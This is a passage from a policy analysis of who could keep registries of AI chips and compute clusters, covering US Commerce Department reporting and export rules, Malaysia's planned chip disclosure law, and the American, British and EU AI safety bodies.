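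The paperwork was a smaller problem. BIS expected all the companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. Companies with clusters this large could manage that, although BIS expected more companies to reach the thresholds over time unless it raised them. BIS had also reserved the right to ask about anything else relevant to safety or national security, so companies could not be sure the estimate would hold. The estimate would also have been too low for the institute's much broader registry, which would have added chip sellers, data centres and resellers.

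Data security is a more serious concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single agency would have known where the largest clusters were, how companies protected their models and which dangerous capabilities the models had shown in tests. The Future of Life Institute wanted the reports to include raw test data too. A spy who broke into these records would learn far more than one who broke into a register of sites and capacities. The agency that keeps a registry could avoid much of this risk by leaving test results to another agency, since it does not need them to count chips.

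BIS answered that section 705 forbids the government to publish or disclose the information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports a fine of up to $10,000 for breaking this confidentiality. These terms protect companies from leaks to competitors but do little against hackers. They are also weaker than statistical confidentiality, because the president, who directs BIS, decides when the exception applies, and because a ban on disclosure does not stop BIS from using the answers against the company that gave them.

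The maximum fine for refusing to report is also $10,000, about a third of the price of one H100.

### After the order

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development. BIS appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal. In practice it is dormant, because a proposed rule is not binding and this one cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority.

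The revocation left in place BIS's survey power, which comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation. BIS still conducts industrial surveys. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. A president could probably ask BIS to start collecting cluster reports again without a new AI law from Congress.

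But the Defense Production Act is temporary. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the survey power among the exceptions. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. It let the act lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The president signed the spending bill that included this draft on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and the final law probably kept the December date.

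Such a lapse could interrupt a registry that depends on regular reports. Even if the executive order had survived and BIS had finished the rule, the notices due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen in the lapse, when BIS probably could not have compelled anyone to send them. BIS would have the same problem with the notices due in January 2027 if Congress missed the December deadline. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and raise both fines to $100,000. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate.

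The executive order let BIS start quickly. BIS sent out its first survey within three months of Biden's signature, while Convergence Analysis thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass a registration law soon. But a registry becomes more useful over time, because each new report can be compared with earlier ones, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Even if BIS had issued a final rule on 11 October 2024, the day the comment period closed, companies would have filed at most two quarterly notices before Trump took office. The rule would have outlasted the order, because BIS would normally have had to repeal it through a separate procedure, but the new administration could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

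Trump objected to the policy, not to BIS's record-keeping, so the revocation is not evidence that BIS would keep a registry badly. An AI safety institute or an energy agency collecting the same reports under that order would have lost its mandate on the same day. BIS's chemical declarations, by contrast, have continued under presidents of both parties because Congress requires them. A similar law for chips could also provide the money that BIS lacked, set fines large enough to matter to the owner of a large cluster, and let the registry holder ask questions without justifying each one as a study of defence production.

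## Export licensing records and the US rule of November 2026

BIS has much firmer authority over exports than over domestic industry. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, unlike the Defense Production Act, which Congress must keep renewing. The 2018 act covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. BIS has long used these powers to license chip sales, and in November 2026 it also used them to ask who rents computing time on exported chips.

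### What a licence file records

An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS what the item is, how many it wants to ship, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour to complete. The answers are a reasonable starting point for a chip record, since they give the model, quantity, owner and destination of a batch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for much more about some chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The exporter must report the chip's performance and peak power draw, describe the physical security at the receiving site and explain how the recipient screens its own customers. The exporter must also list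 any intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips before they ship.

A file like this is part chip record and part cluster record, because it covers both the hardware and the companies that will use it. The laboratory also gives BIS technical expertise without the agency having to hire its own experts. But a laboratory can confirm only a chip's speed and cannot determine where the chip will be a year later.

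The exporter must also state how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, so that BIS can cap sales to China and Macau at 50% of that number. If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s domestically, it can send up to 200,000 to China and Macau, and every extra 1,000 it reports allows another 500. A company that wants to sell more to China therefore gains by overstating its domestic sales. BIS promises to confirm these figures routinely by any method it thinks appropriate, but exporters have to report only a total, not the buyers' names. To check the total properly, BIS would need something like a domestic chip registry.

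Sales inside the United States are the largest gap in the licensing records, but many exports need no licence either. An exporter can still send chips without a BIS licence to a German data centre that serves ordinary European customers. The exporter usually has to file a customs declaration, but this does not identify individual chips. Where BIS has granted a licence, the file shows what the exporter is allowed to ship, but the exporter might ship fewer chips or none. Resale is even harder to track, because a foreign owner may need BIS's permission to resell the chips and smugglers will not apply for it.

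### The control on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this business developed. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether the restriction covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

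BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026 to close this route. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Macau. A company counts as from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

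Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which draw roughly half a megawatt. BIS's 2024 proposal for domestic clusters would have applied only to clusters with at least about 130 times as many chips. However, the new threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies rent, whatever the size of the data centre. A site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence under this control, but a site with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers does not.

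Splitting the work between linked sites does not avoid the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one data centre and 400 at another. Neither site reaches 12 million TPP, but together they provide about 14.2 million. If the sites share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", BIS treats them as linked and counts the total. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the link may be physical or digital. The control also applies if the direct customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

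Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. BIS has made chip sellers responsible for much of the checking that a registry holder would do.

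The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. This deadline applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define, although A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), considers it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP would count.

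Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

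### Which of these are registry entries

The monthly reports are the most complete chip records that the rule produces. According to the National Law Review (2026), each must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports record chips by batch, without serial numbers.

| Requirement | What BIS learns | Equivalent in a registry |
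|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on exempt American recipients | Owner, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date | Chip record for a batch |
| Licences for the five countries | Item, quantity, recipient and stated use | Chip record for a batch |
| Licences for data centres serving restricted companies | Probably the site, the customer and the computing power it rents | Part of a cluster record |
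| Reports on exempt recommender systems | Customer, TPP provided and checks performed | Part of a cluster record |
| Suppliers' records of customer checks | Nothing until BIS asks | Evidence for an audit |

If the supplier files a report, the rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for recommender systems, which are programs that choose which products or posts to show people. But Katten points out that, according to the rule's introduction, operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days, so BIS may have to clarify whether the exemption lasts.

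Unusually, the licences and monthly reports for the five countries also cover transfers within each country. If an American cloud company in Malaysia sells 2,000 chips to another American company there, the seller must report the sale to keep the exemption. If it sells them to a Malaysian company, it needs a licence. In principle, BIS can therefore follow a batch through several owners, which export records alone would not allow. It still may not learn that an owner has moved chips between its own buildings or thrown broken ones away.

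Reporting is also a condition of the exemption, which makes the duty stronger than it looks. If a supplier does not report, its shipment becomes an export without a licence. Nuclear licences work in much the same way. But the new rule imposes no requirements on domestic data centres, so once the reports begin to arrive, BIS may know more about an American company's new chips in Malaysia than about its much larger stock in Virginia.

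The November rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have produced a wider record. The Biden administration published that rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an authorisation that would have let approved companies build data centres in most countries without applying for a licence each time. In return, they would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. To show that they met this minimum, companies would have had to count their chips at home as well as abroad. The new rule gives BIS more detail on fewer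 countries, but it removes this way of getting a domestic count.

### Enforcement at home and abroad

The Export Control Reform Act allows civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can face 20 years in prison. An illegal sale of 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices, could therefore cost the seller over $600 million, compared with at most $10,000 for ignoring a survey under the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, would pay $252 million for illegal exports.

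BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send it controlled American goods. This can be a serious threat to a data centre that needs new chips every few years. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may use the list, or import restrictions, to respond to countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Malaysia has said it will make data centres disclose their chip imports.

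BIS's inspectors have less power abroad than its lawyers do, because they cannot enter foreign data centres at will. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, illustrates this. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents later checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

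Commerce could inspect the sites because Singapore cooperated, and might not have been able to in a less friendly country. It had to ask Nvidia for records, which suggests that BIS did not have a full account of what Megaspeed had bought. A registry would have given investigators a figure to compare with the number of chips in the racks. They would still have needed to visit, because a buyer of diverted chips has a strong reason to keep its paperwork in order.

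Some evidence also suggests that BIS has not fully enforced its existing rules. In May 2026 it issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign offices need licences too. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, replied that renewed enforcement would close only part of the gap. He called on Congress to investigate how many chips Chinese companies had obtained unlawfully. If Congress must investigate to find this out, BIS's licence files evidently do not contain the answer. The new rule also adds applications from five countries and data centres worldwide, which makes Convergence Analysis's warning about BIS's budget more pressing.

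The November rule also means that a data centre applying for a licence before the February deadline may be telling BIS that it has broken the law for three years. BIS now maintains that its 2023 control has always covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company takes more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges violators to come forward. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Some will probably wait and hope that BIS does not notice them. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence information from the public, but it does not stop BIS's licensing staff from sharing it with BIS's investigators.

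BIS's authority over rentals may not survive a court challenge either. The act covers movements of goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that providing computing power did not count as any of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The licences and monthly reports for the five countries look less vulnerable to a challenge, because they concern physical chips crossing borders or changing hands abroad.

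### The bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act would help BIS track resold chips. Senator Cotton's original bill would require location checks on exported chips and would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. This record would effectively be a registry of exported chips, with the advantage that some of the evidence would come from the chips themselves.

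Senators were still considering proposals on chip tracking in mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times. The plan to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence package leaves little time, because any bill not enacted before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Who directs BIS

BIS answers to the president through the Commerce Secretary, and its policy can change quickly. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS issued its rule 38 days later, and now considers each licence application for such sales on its merits instead of refusing by default.

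BIS now demands more information about these chips than it did before the change. But the fee gives the government a financial interest in the sales. If an official found that Nvidia had overstated its domestic shipments, the cap on its sales to China would fall, and so would the government's potential income.

Trade talks have affected BIS's work more directly. In September 2025 it issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, so that they could not keep buying through subsidiaries under other names. Weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA, a service that summarises federal regulations.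 A president could suspend the monthly chip reports in the same way. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China has already complained that the November rule violates understandings between the two governments.

Political direction can also make BIS stricter. BIS announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue this one. If BIS was reluctant, other departments forced it to collect records it would not have asked for itself. This improves coverage in the short term, but a reluctant agency may put little effort into checking the reports and could lose interest once the Treasury turns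 to something else.

There is a respectable argument for this kind of control. Whether to sell advanced chips to a rival is a foreign policy question that affects alliances, trade and military strength, and chip experts have no special authority to decide it. Voters can hold a president responsible for the decision but cannot remove an independent commissioner. An independent regulator that blocked a sale the president had promised, or allowed one he had forbidden, would be making foreign policy without a mandate. Congress seems to have accepted much of this reasoning, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. The exemption also lets BIS act before smugglers can stock up.

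The argument is convincing for licences but much less so for chip counts. Elected leaders may decide how many H200s China can buy, but the number it has bought is a fact, and Congress needs that number to judge their decision. The same political appointees at BIS oversee both licensing and counting. The act does not require this arrangement, and Congress could leave licensing with BIS while giving someone outside the Commerce Department the right to audit the bureau's chip records.

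## Malaysia's attempt to record imported AI chips

Unlike BIS, which works at the seller's end of the chip trade, Malaysia is at the buyer's end. It makes no advanced AI chips but has approved 117 data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose the chips they import. Less than three weeks later he told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips.

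### From export permits to a disclosure law

In March 2025, the US asked Malaysia to make sure that servers with Nvidia chips reached their intended data centres, as Gao and Hawkins reported in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*. Malaysia's first measure came four months later, when the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia.

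News reports give different years for the permit rule. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* dates it to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post carried the same story, from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, with the date as July of the previous year. The earlier date is correct, because MITI issued *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) on 14 July 2025, and the rule took effect immediately.

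MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) uses American TPP thresholds to define the chips it covers. Exporters must notify the ministry 30 days ahead, and a permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. On the form in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, exporters give the chip model, quantity, end user, intended use and route. These details would make a fair record of a batch, though without serial numbers. But MITI receives the form only when somebody wants to move chips out of Malaysia, so a chip that arrives and stays never enters the permit files.

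The directive's legal basis is also shaky. It relies on an act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), notes that on a plain reading exporters need to give notice only if they know or suspect a link to such weapons. Under MITI's guideline, exporters should file the form whenever a chip meets the technical thresholds, so the ministry evidently takes a broader view. A company sending chips to a Chinese chatbot developer could still argue that it did not have to file the form.

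On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia sells, they import. They would also have to report their electricity use, locations, operators and large cloud customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that he did not say whether operators would have to give models or serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

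Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Six days later he told journalists that he had not yet seen documents showing that any tenant had done this. He may have had good reason to believe it was happening, but his ministry had no import records to check.

The plan soon narrowed. In a written reply reported on 24 November, Johari said that data centres would have to declare only GPUs under US export control. He added that MITI did not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

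On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the US for a list of the importers because officials needed it to create records in a "public registry" and monitor later shipments. In CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, he asks how anyone can expect Malaysia to enforce the new American rules without the list.

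### Who holds which records

Malaysia's information gap is partly a problem of coordination, because five public bodies or state companies each hold some of the relevant records.

MITI has the export permits and visits data centres, but The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that importing AI chips requires no permit, so its inspectors have no import figure to compare with the number of chips they find. Unlike a nuclear authority, MITI has records only of lawful exports. Suppose a company imported 10,000 chips, exported 1,000 with permits and has 7,000 left. Two thousand are missing, but an inspector who doesn't know how many were imported can't tell.

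The customs department comes closest to having a record of chip imports, because importers file declarations with it. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* cites a New York Times finding, from trade records, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in the year to June 2025. If journalists could find this out, Malaysian officials could probably have compiled at least a partial list of importers from customs declarations.

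A list like that would miss shipments that were falsely declared. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they found another 30 declared as "electronic components", according to the paper's *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Both shipments were passing through the airport's free trade zone on their way to other Asian countries. They would never have reached a Malaysian data centre, so the planned disclosure law would not have covered them either.

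The June shipment was worth 52.9 million ringgit. A company that deliberately skips the export notice faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), less than half the shipment's value. However, individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years.

Johari told Parliament that some GPUs had entered through neighbouring countries and that the government, even after checking with customs, could not say where they had come from, according to Malaysiakini's *数据中心若没用美管制芯片，佐哈里强调“可照常运作”*. Singapore may be able to supply some of the missing information, because its investigators are examining whether servers that exporters declared as going to Malaysia went somewhere else.

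The Malaysian Investment Development Authority approves new data centres and expansions, according to The Vibes' *Govt to roll out national data centre framework by Oct*. It also has information on operators and tenants, which MITI checked when the US put Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary on the Entity List in November 2026. MITI then announced that the company was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The authority's files are rudimentary cluster records. They probably don't include chip counts, since MITI would have had less need to ask Washington if they did.

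The Digital Ministry is drafting the data centre bill, which it expects to bring before Parliament in 2027. Until Parliament passes it, the ministry has no new powers to demand chip data. It is unclear whether the Digital Ministry or MITI would keep the records afterwards, since Johari announced the disclosure requirement but another minister is responsible for the bill.

Finally, the state power company, Tenaga Nasional, knows each data centre's electricity use and reserved capacity, but not which machines are using the power. The government plans to charge data centres for all the capacity they reserve, even if they do not use it. This is meant to free up the grid, but it would also make reserved capacity a better guide to real activity, because a company that moved its chips elsewhere would have to keep paying to make the data centre look busy.

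### Landlords, tenants and the companies behind them

Johari's announcement made data centre operators responsible for disclosure. In many data centres, however, the operator does not own the chips. Under an arrangement called colocation, the operator provides the building and power, and tenants install their own servers. A tenant may then rent out its computing power to customers the operator does not know.

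Speedmatrix is a tenant of this kind, and MITI says it brings its own servers and chips into Malaysia. The New York Times reported that it ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL Power denied that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and said its Johor sites provided space, power, cooling and connectivity. Both accounts could be true, because a landlord that supplies only these things may not know who is logging in to the servers.

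If a law required operators to report only the GPUs they import, it could miss the chips altogether. A landlord in YTL's position could truthfully report none, because its tenant imported them. The law would need to require whoever owns or imports the chips to report them, and landlords to report separately who their tenants are. Officials could then compare the two lists and question any tenant that a landlord had named but that had filed nothing.

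Data centre landlords will find it easier to report power than chips. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix and is now ending the contracts because of the US blacklisting. DayOne could put the 18 megawatts in a cluster record straight away, but Speedmatrix would have to supply the number of chips and the names of its customers.

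Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators had signed them with their clients and had never had to disclose customer data. A law can override a private contract, but operators will want to know who can read what they report. Tan recommended a secure and confidential reporting system, which would be hard to combine with a fully public registry. Officials could publish national totals and keep company names in a restricted file.

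Tenants know who the final user is, but a tenant secretly serving a restricted Chinese customer would not volunteer the customer's name. MITI would need customer contracts, network records or access to the servers to find the final user, and a count of imported GPUs provides none of these.

### Chips the register would leave out

Recording only chips under US control means less paperwork for data centres with ordinary equipment and lets Malaysia concentrate on the chips Washington cares about. Johari warned Parliament that Malaysia could lose its trade with the United States if it did nothing, and put its exports there at 233 billion ringgit in the previous year. His government may value a small registry that keeps this trade open more than a complete one.

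But the registry would be a poor measure of the country's computing power. A data centre filled with powerful Chinese chips outside US control would not have to declare any of them, and one with both kinds of chip would appear smaller than it is. The registry's coverage would also change whenever Washington changed its rules. If the US stopped controlling a chip, Malaysia would no longer count new imports of it, even though the chip was as powerful as before. These would be serious flaws if Malaysia ever had to declare its clusters under an international agreement.

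Malaysia already has a definition it could use instead. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the 2025 directive is not limited to chips of American origin, although the accompanying announcement was. The directive covers any chip with enough processing power, expressly including tensor processing units, the kind of AI chip Google designs. If the new law used "GPU" literally, it might leave those out even when the US controls them.

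Officials have since added a third description. On 30 November, MITI's deputy minister said the government had told data centres with advanced chips "of five nanometres and below" to follow the new US rules, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The five-nanometre figure refers to a generation of chip manufacturing, not to performance. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, above the main US threshold of 4,800, but TSMC makes it with a seven-nanometre process. An operator of A100s would therefore be covered by one Malaysian description but not another. The bill's drafters could avoid this inconsistency by using the TPP thresholds in the directive.

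### Starting without the exporter's files

A seller's records can be much better than MITI's for tracing chips. A server rack found in Shanghai contained 72 advanced Nvidia chips that China could not legally buy. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, used the serial numbers to find that it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample. The Malaysian permit rule was already in force by then, but neither MITI's permit form nor its planned count of GPUs requires the serial numbers Gigabyte used to trace the rack.

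Malaysia has therefore asked others for the data. Besides the request to Washington, Johari urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. The request to Nvidia may be more useful for chips already in the country, because many of them probably arrived without a BIS licence. The US began requiring one for Malaysia in general only in November 2026. BIS itself had to ask Nvidia for records when it investigated Megaspeed. Malaysia would also need lists from server makers such as Gigabyte.

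BIS will now receive licence applications and monthly reports on chips going to Malaysia. If it shares them, MITI can compare American shipment figures with its own arrival figures. But BIS would have to be willing to share company information that US law generally keeps from the public, and Malaysia would depend on a foreign agency to keep sending it. If Malaysia merely copied the American list into its registry, other governments would have no independent check on the American figures.

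As the importing state, Malaysia has one advantage in physical access. Its officials already visit data centres in Johor, which BIS cannot enter without Malaysia's cooperation. Malaysia could also require importers to register each server's serial number on arrival, perhaps as a condition of investment approval or a grid connection, so that inspectors would later know which servers they should find. Countries that import uranium achieve much the same thing by requiring a licence to hold it.

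MITI may hesitate to impose such a condition because it has the same conflict between regulation and promotion as the US Commerce Department. It describes itself as the "primary driver in positioning Malaysia as a preferred destination for quality investments", and data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

BIS is an attractive registry holder partly because American companies design and sell most of the chips, so it can demand their records. An export control office in an importing country lacks that power over the sellers. If Malaysia gave its registry to the office that issues MITI's export permits, that office would start with records of chips leaving the country but not of chips entering it. Customs would be a better source for arrivals, and the investment authority for sites and tenants. The sellers' records could be used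 to check both.

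## AI safety institutes in the US and UK, and the EU AI Office

Malaysian officials can visit a data centre but have no import records to compare with the chips they find there. The American and British AI safety institutes have staff who could use such records well, but neither institute can order a company to provide them. The European Union's AI Office, a technical body inside the European Commission, has been able to demand information from AI developers since 2 August 2026. The first months of this power give some evidence on whether an institute can compel companies to report and still get their voluntary help.

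### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under the executive order that BIS later relied on for its proposed cluster reports. President Trump revoked the order but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because Trump had just ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is still better known as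 CAISI.

No act of Congress defines CAISI's job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The agency cannot make a developer submit a model for testing, and it has even less power over a cloud company that owns chips but develops no models.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June 2026, would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer expects this to make the centre more stable but change little of what it does, so companies could still decline to answer its questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Senate bill would instead create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. CAISI's role could also change in early 2027. TechRadar's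 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a White House group formed in October has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI.

CAISI has a small budget and staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. CAISI could probably afford the bookkeeping for a few dozen clusters, since some national nuclear authorities manage with five people. Inspecting the clusters would cost much more, and the money might come out of model testing.

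CAISI has access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. NIST describes the agreements as covering model testing, research and information sharing, and does not mention chips or clusters.

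### The British institute

Britain also founded its institute in November 2023, and since 2025 has called it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would take over responsibility for the institute.

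UK AISI has no statutory powers either. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, described its testing as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers and said it had tested more than 30 models. Narayan, who now attends cabinet as AI minister, said in August 2026 that he would consider compulsory testing before release if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The plans he announced in October did not include it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and put no obligation on developers.

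Members of Parliament have proposed stronger measures. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build such a system. Advanced chips would be an obvious candidate for these controls, so the bill is the closest Britain has come to a mandate for a compute registry. But Sobel introduced it without government support, and few such bills become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled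 for 13 November.

Members of the House of Lords proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the government rejected the proposal. A minister with this power would have needed to know which data centres ran which systems, and so would have needed something close to a set of cluster records.

### Testing models, estimating computing power and auditing chips

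The best argument for giving the registry to an AI safety institute is its technical expertise, but that expertise is mostly in testing models. Checking a registry instead requires estimating how much computing power a training run needs and auditing the hardware.

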